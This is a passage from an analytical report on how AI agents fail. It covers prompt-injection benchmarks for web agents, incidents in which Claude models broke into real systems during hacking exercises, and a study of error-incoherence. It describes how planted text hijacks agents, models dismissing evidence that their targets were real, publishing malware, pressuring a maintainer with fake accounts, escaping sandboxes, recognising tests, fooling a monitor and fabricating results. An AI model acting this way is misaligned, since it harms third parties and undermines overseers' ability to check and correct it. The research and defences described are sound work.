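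An attack can also go unfinished for different reasons. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task. After reading the planted text, the agent took a step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half the cases. Sometimes it later went back to the user's task. Often it became confused and clicked on irrelevant items, even when its reasoning indicated it was trying to do what the attacker wanted. Both outcomes lower the ratio, although only the first is a recovery.

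Diverted agents also sometimes completed the user's task. Planted text diverted the o1 agent in the table in 86 per cent of runs, and the agent completed the user's task in 70 per cent, so both must have happened in at least 56 per cent of runs.

### Security by incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". Most of their attacker's goals require several correct steps in a row, which the agents of the time could not complete reliably. On ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks with no attacker present, o1 succeeded 21 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 2 per cent. In this report's terms, a typical hijacked agent took up the attacker's goal and then failed at it incompetently. Evtimov and colleagues warn that more capable agents may be less secure unless developers add proper protection, because the skills that make them better at users' tasks will also make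 them better at an attacker's.

The argument is sound but limited, and the paper's own figures don't show a close link between the danger and general skill. On the ordinary tasks, GPT-4o scored 19 per cent when it read pages as text, almost the same as o1. Without the extra warning, it finished the attacker's task in only 1 of 27 diverted runs, compared with 14 of 72 for o1. The software around the models may explain part of this difference, since o1 could still read its last few pages and GPT-4o received only the current one. An agent that forgets the instruction as soon as it leaves the page is hard to hijack for long. But memory alone wasn't enough for an attack to succeed. GPT-4o-mini had the same memory as o1 but never finished the attacker's task, and it completed only 30 per cent of the users' tasks in that software.

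Many agents began to follow planted instructions that said a project had to be deleted before someone could comment on it, even though, as Evtimov and colleagues point out, there is no reason for such a requirement. The reasoning model o1 did so most often, though one might hope that better reasoning would prevent this.

### Whether abler agents finish more attacks

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, StakeBench, tests newer models. It uses a working copy of an online shop in which attackers can write reviews, set the accompanying ratings and supply product descriptions. The agents are two publicly available systems: NanoBrowser, which has separate modules for planning and navigation, and BrowserUse, which runs as a single agent. Each ran with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries it out, so the figures correspond to the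 second of WASP's measures:

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted | Erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% | 3.9% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% | 9.8% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 4.9% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% | 28.9% |

The success rates of 42 to 69 per cent cannot safely be compared with WASP's 1 to 17 per cent, so the difference does not confirm the warning. Buying the wrong product when the agent was already going to buy something takes less work than seizing control of a software project. Wang and colleagues also tested their attacks on other models first and kept those that agents could reliably carry out.

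One of Wang and colleagues' smaller experiments is better evidence. They gave BrowserUse the same induced-purchase attack from different starting points. The attack succeeded in 70.8 per cent of runs when the agent began on the shop's home page and had to find the planted text, and in 97.2 per cent when it began at the text. If the agent was equally susceptible on arrival in both cases, it reached the text in about 73 per cent of the runs from the home page (0.708 ÷ 0.972) and went wrong before the attacker could affect it in the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that their success rates should be read as a lower bound for more capable agents, which will get lost less often.

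Incompetence protects users in two ways. A weak agent may never reach the attacker's text, and if it does, it may fail to carry out the instructions. Both protections should disappear as the agent gets better at ordinary browsing, regardless of how its willingness to obey such instructions changes.

### Whether newer models are harder to divert

The evidence on that readiness is mixed. Without the extra warning, WASP's planted text diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 45 runs, nearly as many as the 49 for its predecessor. In StakeBench, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5, generally the stronger model, cut the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by only 1 point in BrowserUse. StakeBench doesn't record diversions that fell short of a successful attack, so its figures can't be split the way WASP's can.

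A more capable model may compare what it reads with other information on the page. Wang and colleagues took a hostile review that tried to get the agent to cancel an order and paired it with either a bad rating, which matched its tone, or a good one. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time with the bad rating and 19.4 per cent with the good one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86.1 per cent of the time with either rating. The mismatch helps GPT-5 resist the attack, but this isn't a reliable defence because an attacker who writes the review also sets the rating and can make the two match.

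Trends in attack success are also harder to interpret because models can recognise tests. *WARP* examined six leading models on WASP and three other prompt-injection benchmarks. When asked what a run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On one of the benchmarks, DoomArena, adding an explicit cue that the run was a test lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, whereas an unrelated cue of the same length did not. A falling success rate may therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests, and agents may be easier to hijack on real sites than on benchmarks.

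Fixed tests can also make an agent look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. *MUZZLE* (2026) automates the search for attacks and found 44 distinct ones against the web applications it examined, including three that crossed from one application to another. That count does not measure how likely an agent is to fall for any of them. Developers report their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but Evtimov and colleagues complained in 2025 that many of the underlying tests were not public, so outsiders could not repeat them or track the risk from one model to the next.

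There is good reason, and some experimental evidence, to expect more capable agents to complete more of the attacks that divert them. It is still unclear whether newer models are diverted less often, and by enough to offset the higher completion rate.

### Agents that serve the user and the attacker

An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task, so a user who checks only whether the task was done would not notice it. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism", and their figures imply that it is common. Attacks aimed at the user, such as unwanted purchases or the disclosure of personal information, succeeded in about 50 per cent of runs with both agents but disrupted the task in only about 19 per cent. Even if the attack succeeded in every disrupted run, it must have succeeded without disrupting the task in at least about 31 per cent of all runs.

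Attacks aimed at other sellers, for instance by distorting reviews or cancelling orders, succeeded slightly more often, in 57 to 60 per cent of runs. They were easier to notice because they disrupted the user's task about twice as often. When a planted review steers an agent to one product, the user may still get an acceptable purchase and have little reason to complain, while the competing sellers bear the loss.

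An agent that completes its task has met its stated goal, but someone who sends an agent shopping also expects it to keep their address private and not to buy things on a stranger's orders. If we count these unspoken limits as part of the intended goal, an agent that completes the task but breaks them has failed competently, like the simulated teams described earlier that kept their reward while breaking their safety limits.

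How well the agent serves both sides depends heavily on how close their wishes are. Wang and colleagues varied an induced-purchase attack so that the attacker wanted a product from the category the user was shopping for, a product from another category, or something other than a purchase:

| What the attacker wanted | BrowserUse: attack succeeded | BrowserUse: task disrupted | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: task disrupted |
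|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product in the same category | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| Product in another category | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

The same planted text can affect an agent differently depending on how close the attacker's aim is to the user's. When the aims were close, the agents usually failed competently and left the task intact. When they were far apart, the attack succeeded less often but did more collateral damage. BrowserUse behaved erratically in 26 per cent of those runs, compared with 11 per cent when the product was in the same category.

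StakeBench also reports erratic behaviour, such as repeated loops and unstable navigation, in 29 per cent of runs with BrowserUse and Gemini 2.5 Flash but in no more than 5 per cent of runs with GPT-5 in either agent. In a few of the attacks, the attacker's goal was to make the agent loop, so looping meant the attack had succeeded.

GPT-5 judged all of these runs, including its own. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with human annotators' labels on half of the runs, and the two agreed 88 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the measure. The agents also disrupted some tasks when no attacker was present, though less often than under attack.

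### Hiding the text from the agent

A browser can withhold planted instructions from an agent that can't be trusted to ignore them. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and other text that the site's owner can't vouch for with labelled placeholders before the agent receives the page. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it asks a second, isolated model, which can reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so the reply can't contain an instruction.

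Tests of the method used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With masking, the agents completed as many tasks on ten purpose-built websites as they did without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Strengthened versions of the WASP attacks never succeeded. This doesn't show whether these newer models are harder to divert, because the agents never received the attackers' text. The guarantee holds only if the site owner is honest and every part of the page is labelled correctly.

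Masking protects an agent more completely against planted instructions than against false information. Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text reaches a language model can control its output, so a planted review could still make the isolated model answer with a wrong number or a false "yes". The agent would then act on that answer as competently as the yacht's crew acted on their chart. Masking web pages also wouldn't correct a false description of the agent's situation in its own instructions, such as the claim, given to Claude models, that the real internet was a simulation.

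## Claude models told that the real internet was a simulation

A false statement in an agent's instructions can mislead it, as a false web page can. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the computers of real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew the connection was open.

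The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, called the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking ability before release, so it runs them without the safeguards that block hacking in its products. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts called the environment a simulation and did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

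The yacht's crew had only a false chart to go by. Each Claude model, by contrast, read one false statement about the internet at the start, then worked for 10 to 34 hours with accurate outputs. This raises the question of how much of what happened was due to the false statement.

### What the four models did

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

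Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user on a fictional company's chat application. After many failed attempts on the intended target, it discovered a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. This happened in four runs. In the most aggressive run, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

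Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged. It took well over a thousand further actions to get the account it needed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. Mythos 5 believed the scanners were scripted parts of the exercise, and it used login details leaked by one of them to enter that firm's database.

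An internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test environment automatically shut it down. The model went looking for the machine and reached the internet. It then ran a series of tests to check whether the internet was real, and concluded it was inside a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring computers were other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

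The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, realised that the task was impossible and tried to abort it, but a second configuration error blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information there. It assumed that whatever it found belonged to the exercise, though none of its reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others.

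The same false statement therefore led to different beliefs. Mythos 5 and the research model treated the internet as fake, while Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and thought it had permission. Anthropic found no sign in any incident that a model was pursuing a goal other than its assigned task. The models' persistence was more striking than their ingenuity, since the intrusions relied on basic techniques.

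### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

Anthropic used resampling to test what had led Mythos 5 to take the harmful step. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, edited what came before, and let the model continue from there many times. Another language model graded whether Mythos 5 still took the harmful step.

They also checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise real outputs. They showed each output from the run, without the history, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1 per cent, as real. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

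The gap overstates the bias somewhat. The copies had not read the prompt, and a model that has good reason to expect a simulation should need more convincing than one with no expectation at all. Test environments for hacking often include realistic details, as Anthropic noted in July, so a realistic target proves little. But a strong expectation should still give way as evidence accumulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt justifies odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each new output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulated one. After n independent outputs, the odds in favour of a simulation are

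1,000 ÷ 2ⁿ

After ten such outputs, the odds that the internet is real are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Being told that it was a simulation can excuse a model for explaining away the early signs, but hardly for still doing so after more than a thousand actions. The model could then keep believing the claim only by supposing that the simulation was a perfect replica, in which every output would look the same. There is good reason to distrust that idea, because no evidence could count against it.

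By contrast, Mythos 5 became less likely over most of the run to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure was about 15 per cent by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 30 per cent near the end, after the software had condensed the long history for the second time. The first condensing had lowered the figure, so it is hard to say how condensing affected the model's view.

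In the most informative experiment, the researchers added technical signs that Mythos 5's surroundings were real, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to the plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the sealed-off area meant for the test, stayed near 45 per cent. When the researchers changed the evidence earlier, while the model was still exploring, it acted outside the sandbox in 74 to 89 per cent of replays, again with no clear response to the evidence.

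A model may hedge more without changing its mind, since it can write "this might be real" while still thinking that very unlikely. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was going ahead in that case, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. Going ahead looks consistent with that belief only if a small chance of attacking strangers is acceptable. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test of whether the internet was real, though the effort would have been small compared with the risk.

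An unambiguous statement worked much better. When the researchers added a line to an output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 in every replay abandoned its original route to publishing the package. In 22 per cent of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This is the nearest the experiments come to restoring the true observation. The result is what one would expect of an agent that still pursues the flag but does not attack a target it identifies as real.

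The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the harmful step:

| Turns between reminder and harmful step | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has just received. The method may exaggerate this effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original transcript, which had no reminder, the edited history shows the model already ignoring the rule, and the replayed model may just be continuing that behavior. But real agents do accumulate long histories, and a reminder given only at the start of a 30-hour run would end up much more than three turns back.

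### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' "false belief" that everything within reach was part of the exercise, a belief it said they had reached "arguably reasonably". It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but added that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

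By September, Anthropic had changed its view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is doing, and recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier models, so it did not regard them as new kinds of failure, but the consequences were more severe than before.

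Some of the evidence for bias comes from Mythos 5's answers to questions. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. An honest report of what the model believed should not depend on who would read it. When the model had admitted that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

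Anthropic also used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. Of 234 actions whose reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, 44 (19 per cent) had translations containing a signal that it was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the translations sometimes contain fabrications.

The bias also affected a second model, an automatic monitor that Anthropic uses to check transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the false claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

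### How much the false premise explains

The false premise explains most in the case of Opus 4.7, although the belief that mattered was about permission. When asked during the attack, the model said in 89 per cent of its answers that the company was real, and in 75 per cent that it had authorisation. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company's site, and added different pieces of information:

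| Information added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made none, since the model already accepted that. This is how an agent that mistakenly believed it had permission should respond, but the model had formed that belief carelessly. In replays, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

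The research model is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the chances are not independent, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

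This model's behaviour did depend on what it believed. It never stopped when the researchers gave the company a fictitious name, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It had also been fairly diligent, deliberating for about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But it too interpreted the evidence one-sidedly. It took 31 per cent of its findings as signs of the real internet, whereas a separate copy that was shown the same findings one at a time took 66 per cent that way. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence of reality, it left the real targets alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Such a search could eventually lead it to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

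Pressure to finish seems to have contributed as much as the premise. The research model's target had disappeared, the early Opus 4.6 had broken its target, and Opus 4.7 had failed for about 1,800 actions before it looked elsewhere. When the researchers gave the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and promised no penalty for using it, the model used it in every replay that started where it discovered the loss of its target. It used the command in 40 per cent of the replays that started later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. The early Opus 4.6 had wanted a way to end its task from the beginning.

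The false premise explains why Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a simulation, but not how it dealt with the answer. An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this, because AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

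Nobody had left a connection open by mistake in that test, yet Mythos 5 again reasoned that the people it dealt with were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation for AISI and found that the model often gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The comparison is imperfect because the network with the flag really was simulated, which gave the model some reason to think the rest was too. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that Anthropic's false sentence was the main cause.

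Timing mattered in AISI's incident too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports further replays by Anthropic. Placing a warning about harm to real people in the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the model started the attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5 per cent. Corrections seem to work much better before an agent has committed to a course of action than after.

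The cleanest experiment would rerun Anthropic's original exercises from the start with an accurate prompt and nothing else changed. Anthropic reports no such run, though it suggested in July that an accurate prompt might have changed Claude's behaviour. Until someone tries this, how much of the failure the false sentence caused remains a matter of judgement.

### Where the readiness to assume a simulation came from

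Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the bias and found no single cause. One likely contributor is that the environments models learn in are mostly simulations. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the website or application it was using was fake. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, saying it was in a sandbox anyway.

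The statement about the sandbox was true. A model that learns in sandboxes that nothing it touches is real has no chance to discover that this is false elsewhere, much as the CoinRun agents had no chance to discover that the coin could be somewhere other than on the right. The parallel is limited, because this kind of justification became rarer during Mythos 5's training, which suggests that training did not generally reward it. Mythos 5 still used it more often than most other recent models.

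Anthropic probably made matters worse by its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of which had practised in environments built to teach limits, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Employees found the version without this training more usable, and its results in alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing these environments a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of them. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

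### How far the evidence can be trusted

Anthropic was assessing its own models and had an interest in the outcome both times. In July the milder explanation favored the company, and in September it was preparing to show that newer models behave better. The September assessment is more critical of Anthropic than the July one, and the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. But outsiders can't rerun most of the experiments, because they don't have access to the research model or to the other models' internal activity.

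Language models graded most of the results. Anthropic's researchers read the flagged outputs but could not verify all of them, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. The drop from 69 to 23 per cent for Opus 4.7 is therefore more reliable than either figure. Resampling is also imperfect because each replay starts from a partial transcript in which the model has usually already done something harmful. Some of what looks like determination may be a tendency to continue a text the way it began.

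Replications from scratch avoid that weakness, but their environments really are simulated. They therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly recognises a simulation and acts accordingly from one that would call any environment simulated. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that had no solution within their stated scope, with an automated auditor trying to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In 76 per cent of those harmful runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

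Because of this difficulty, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Their work is the best outside check on the general finding so far, though it concerns AISI's incident and not the four that Anthropic disclosed.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate those four with wide access to transcripts and staff. Its findings do not appear to be public yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based solely on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Another METR report, published on 5 November, covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using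 AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

### Whether other models would have stopped

Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually prone to this failure. In the simulated capture-the-flag tasks, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, less than half the rate of Mythos 5. Both did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

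The trend continued in November with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. It had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Web agents on one benchmark were harder to hijack when they were given a cue that they were in a test, but Mythos 5 used the idea that nothing was real to excuse its actions.

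There is less evidence comparing Claude with other companies' models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack on the software project in 83 per cent of replays from one point in AISI's transcript, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from several providers. Google has said that its Gemini model stopped in comparable incidents. Anthropic said the same of its research model in July, but the later replays showed that the model seldom stopped, so a single good outcome is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

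### A deliberate version of the falsehood

Claude had already been deliberately deceived in a similar way. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms, told Claude the work was defensive testing, and split it into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, while the operators made the main decisions. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The deception misled Claude about the purpose of the work and the authority behind it, much as Opus 4.7 misjudged its permission, but left Claude's skill largely intact.

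Claude's skill was uneven, however. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally fabricated results. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Nothing suggests that the pretext caused the fabrications, since language models also invent results in honest work. Claude therefore combined competent work on a false premise with ordinary incompetence, which gave the targets a little protection, as it had for the users of the early web agents.

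## Whether language models' errors are consistent or scattered

Most of the cases so far are known because something striking happened, or because an attacker was trying to make it happen. To find out how language models usually fail, researchers have to give the same model the same task many times and compare its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their study is the main evidence that capable models often fail without pursuing any goal.

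The idea goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later joined the study. Many fears about advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal very consistently. Sohl-Dickstein objected that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The study divides a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average:

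error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Hägele and colleagues measure how scattered a model's errors are by adding up the variance over a set of questions and dividing it by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

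We can write an answer to a four-option question as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If the first option is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Two models could each pick the right option 10 per cent of the time but make different errors. The first might pick the same wrong option the other 90 per cent of the time, while the second might pick each wrong option 30 per cent of the time.

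| | Fixed on one wrong option | Spread over three wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Error | 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.80 |
| Bias² | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 |
| Variance | 1.80 − 1.62 = 0.18 | 1.80 − 1.08 = 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.18 ÷ 1.80 = 0.10 | 0.72 ÷ 1.80 = 0.40 |

A model that guesses blindly among the four options scores 0.50. The second model's mistakes are about as scattered as they can be, but it scores only 0.40 because it picks the right answer less often than chance.

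The measure also depends on accuracy. If a model picks the right option with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that makes this mistake in 90 per cent of attempts scores 0.1, and a model that makes it in 10 per cent scores 0.9. A high score can therefore mean that a model occasionally makes one particular mistake.

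### Thirty attempts at every question

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of openly available models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of advanced science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as well as questions about matters such as being disconnected. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench, where the error depends on how many automatic tests the repaired code fails. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

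The analysis of the multiple-choice questions mainly used a version of the decomposition based on the logarithms of probabilities. The squared-error version gave qualitatively similar results.

The clearest pattern was that error-incoherence was higher on questions a model reasoned about for longer. In SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers in nearly every attempt, but the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

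Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why errors are more scattered after longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Average accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. This rules out the explanation that longer attempts merely contain more mistakes, but it does not show that long reasoning causes the scatter. Some questions may allow only one plausible short argument but several plausible long ones, in which case longer attempts would end in more varied answers with any model.

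Larger models were not consistently more or less scattered. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. The rise may also be less worrying than it sounds, because error-incoherence can increase when a model gets better at a question. If a model's accuracy on a hard question improves from 10 to 50 per cent, and its wrong answer is always the same, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

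In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which they interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. The networks' outputs had no randomness, so the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task.

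### The dispute over what incoherence means

RobertM soon criticised the study in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepting that error-incoherence rises with task length but rejecting most of what the study concludes from this. RobertM argues that the word "incoherence" suggests a confused agent, when the measure only describes how errors vary, so a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the paper emphasised the wrong results on model size, since in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the Gemma3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

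In a reply below the post, one member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They distinguished this from the number of errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run agree with one another. In another reply, a team member defended the research but conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result on length their most robust finding.

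RobertM and the team still disagree about what the measure implies for much more capable systems. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost entirely "incoherent", and asks why this should reassure anyone that it has no hostile goals. The team replied that any wrong goal such a model pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time. That follows only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. RobertM pointed out that a model that hid its goal during the test would show little bias, and several of the models described earlier could often recognise a test.

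A commenter also objected that the measure would count some deliberate variation as incoherence. In games against opponents, such as poker, the best strategy often involves randomising, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. The objection has little force for multiple-choice questions and software tests, where varying the answer brings no advantage.

### Newer models and longer tasks

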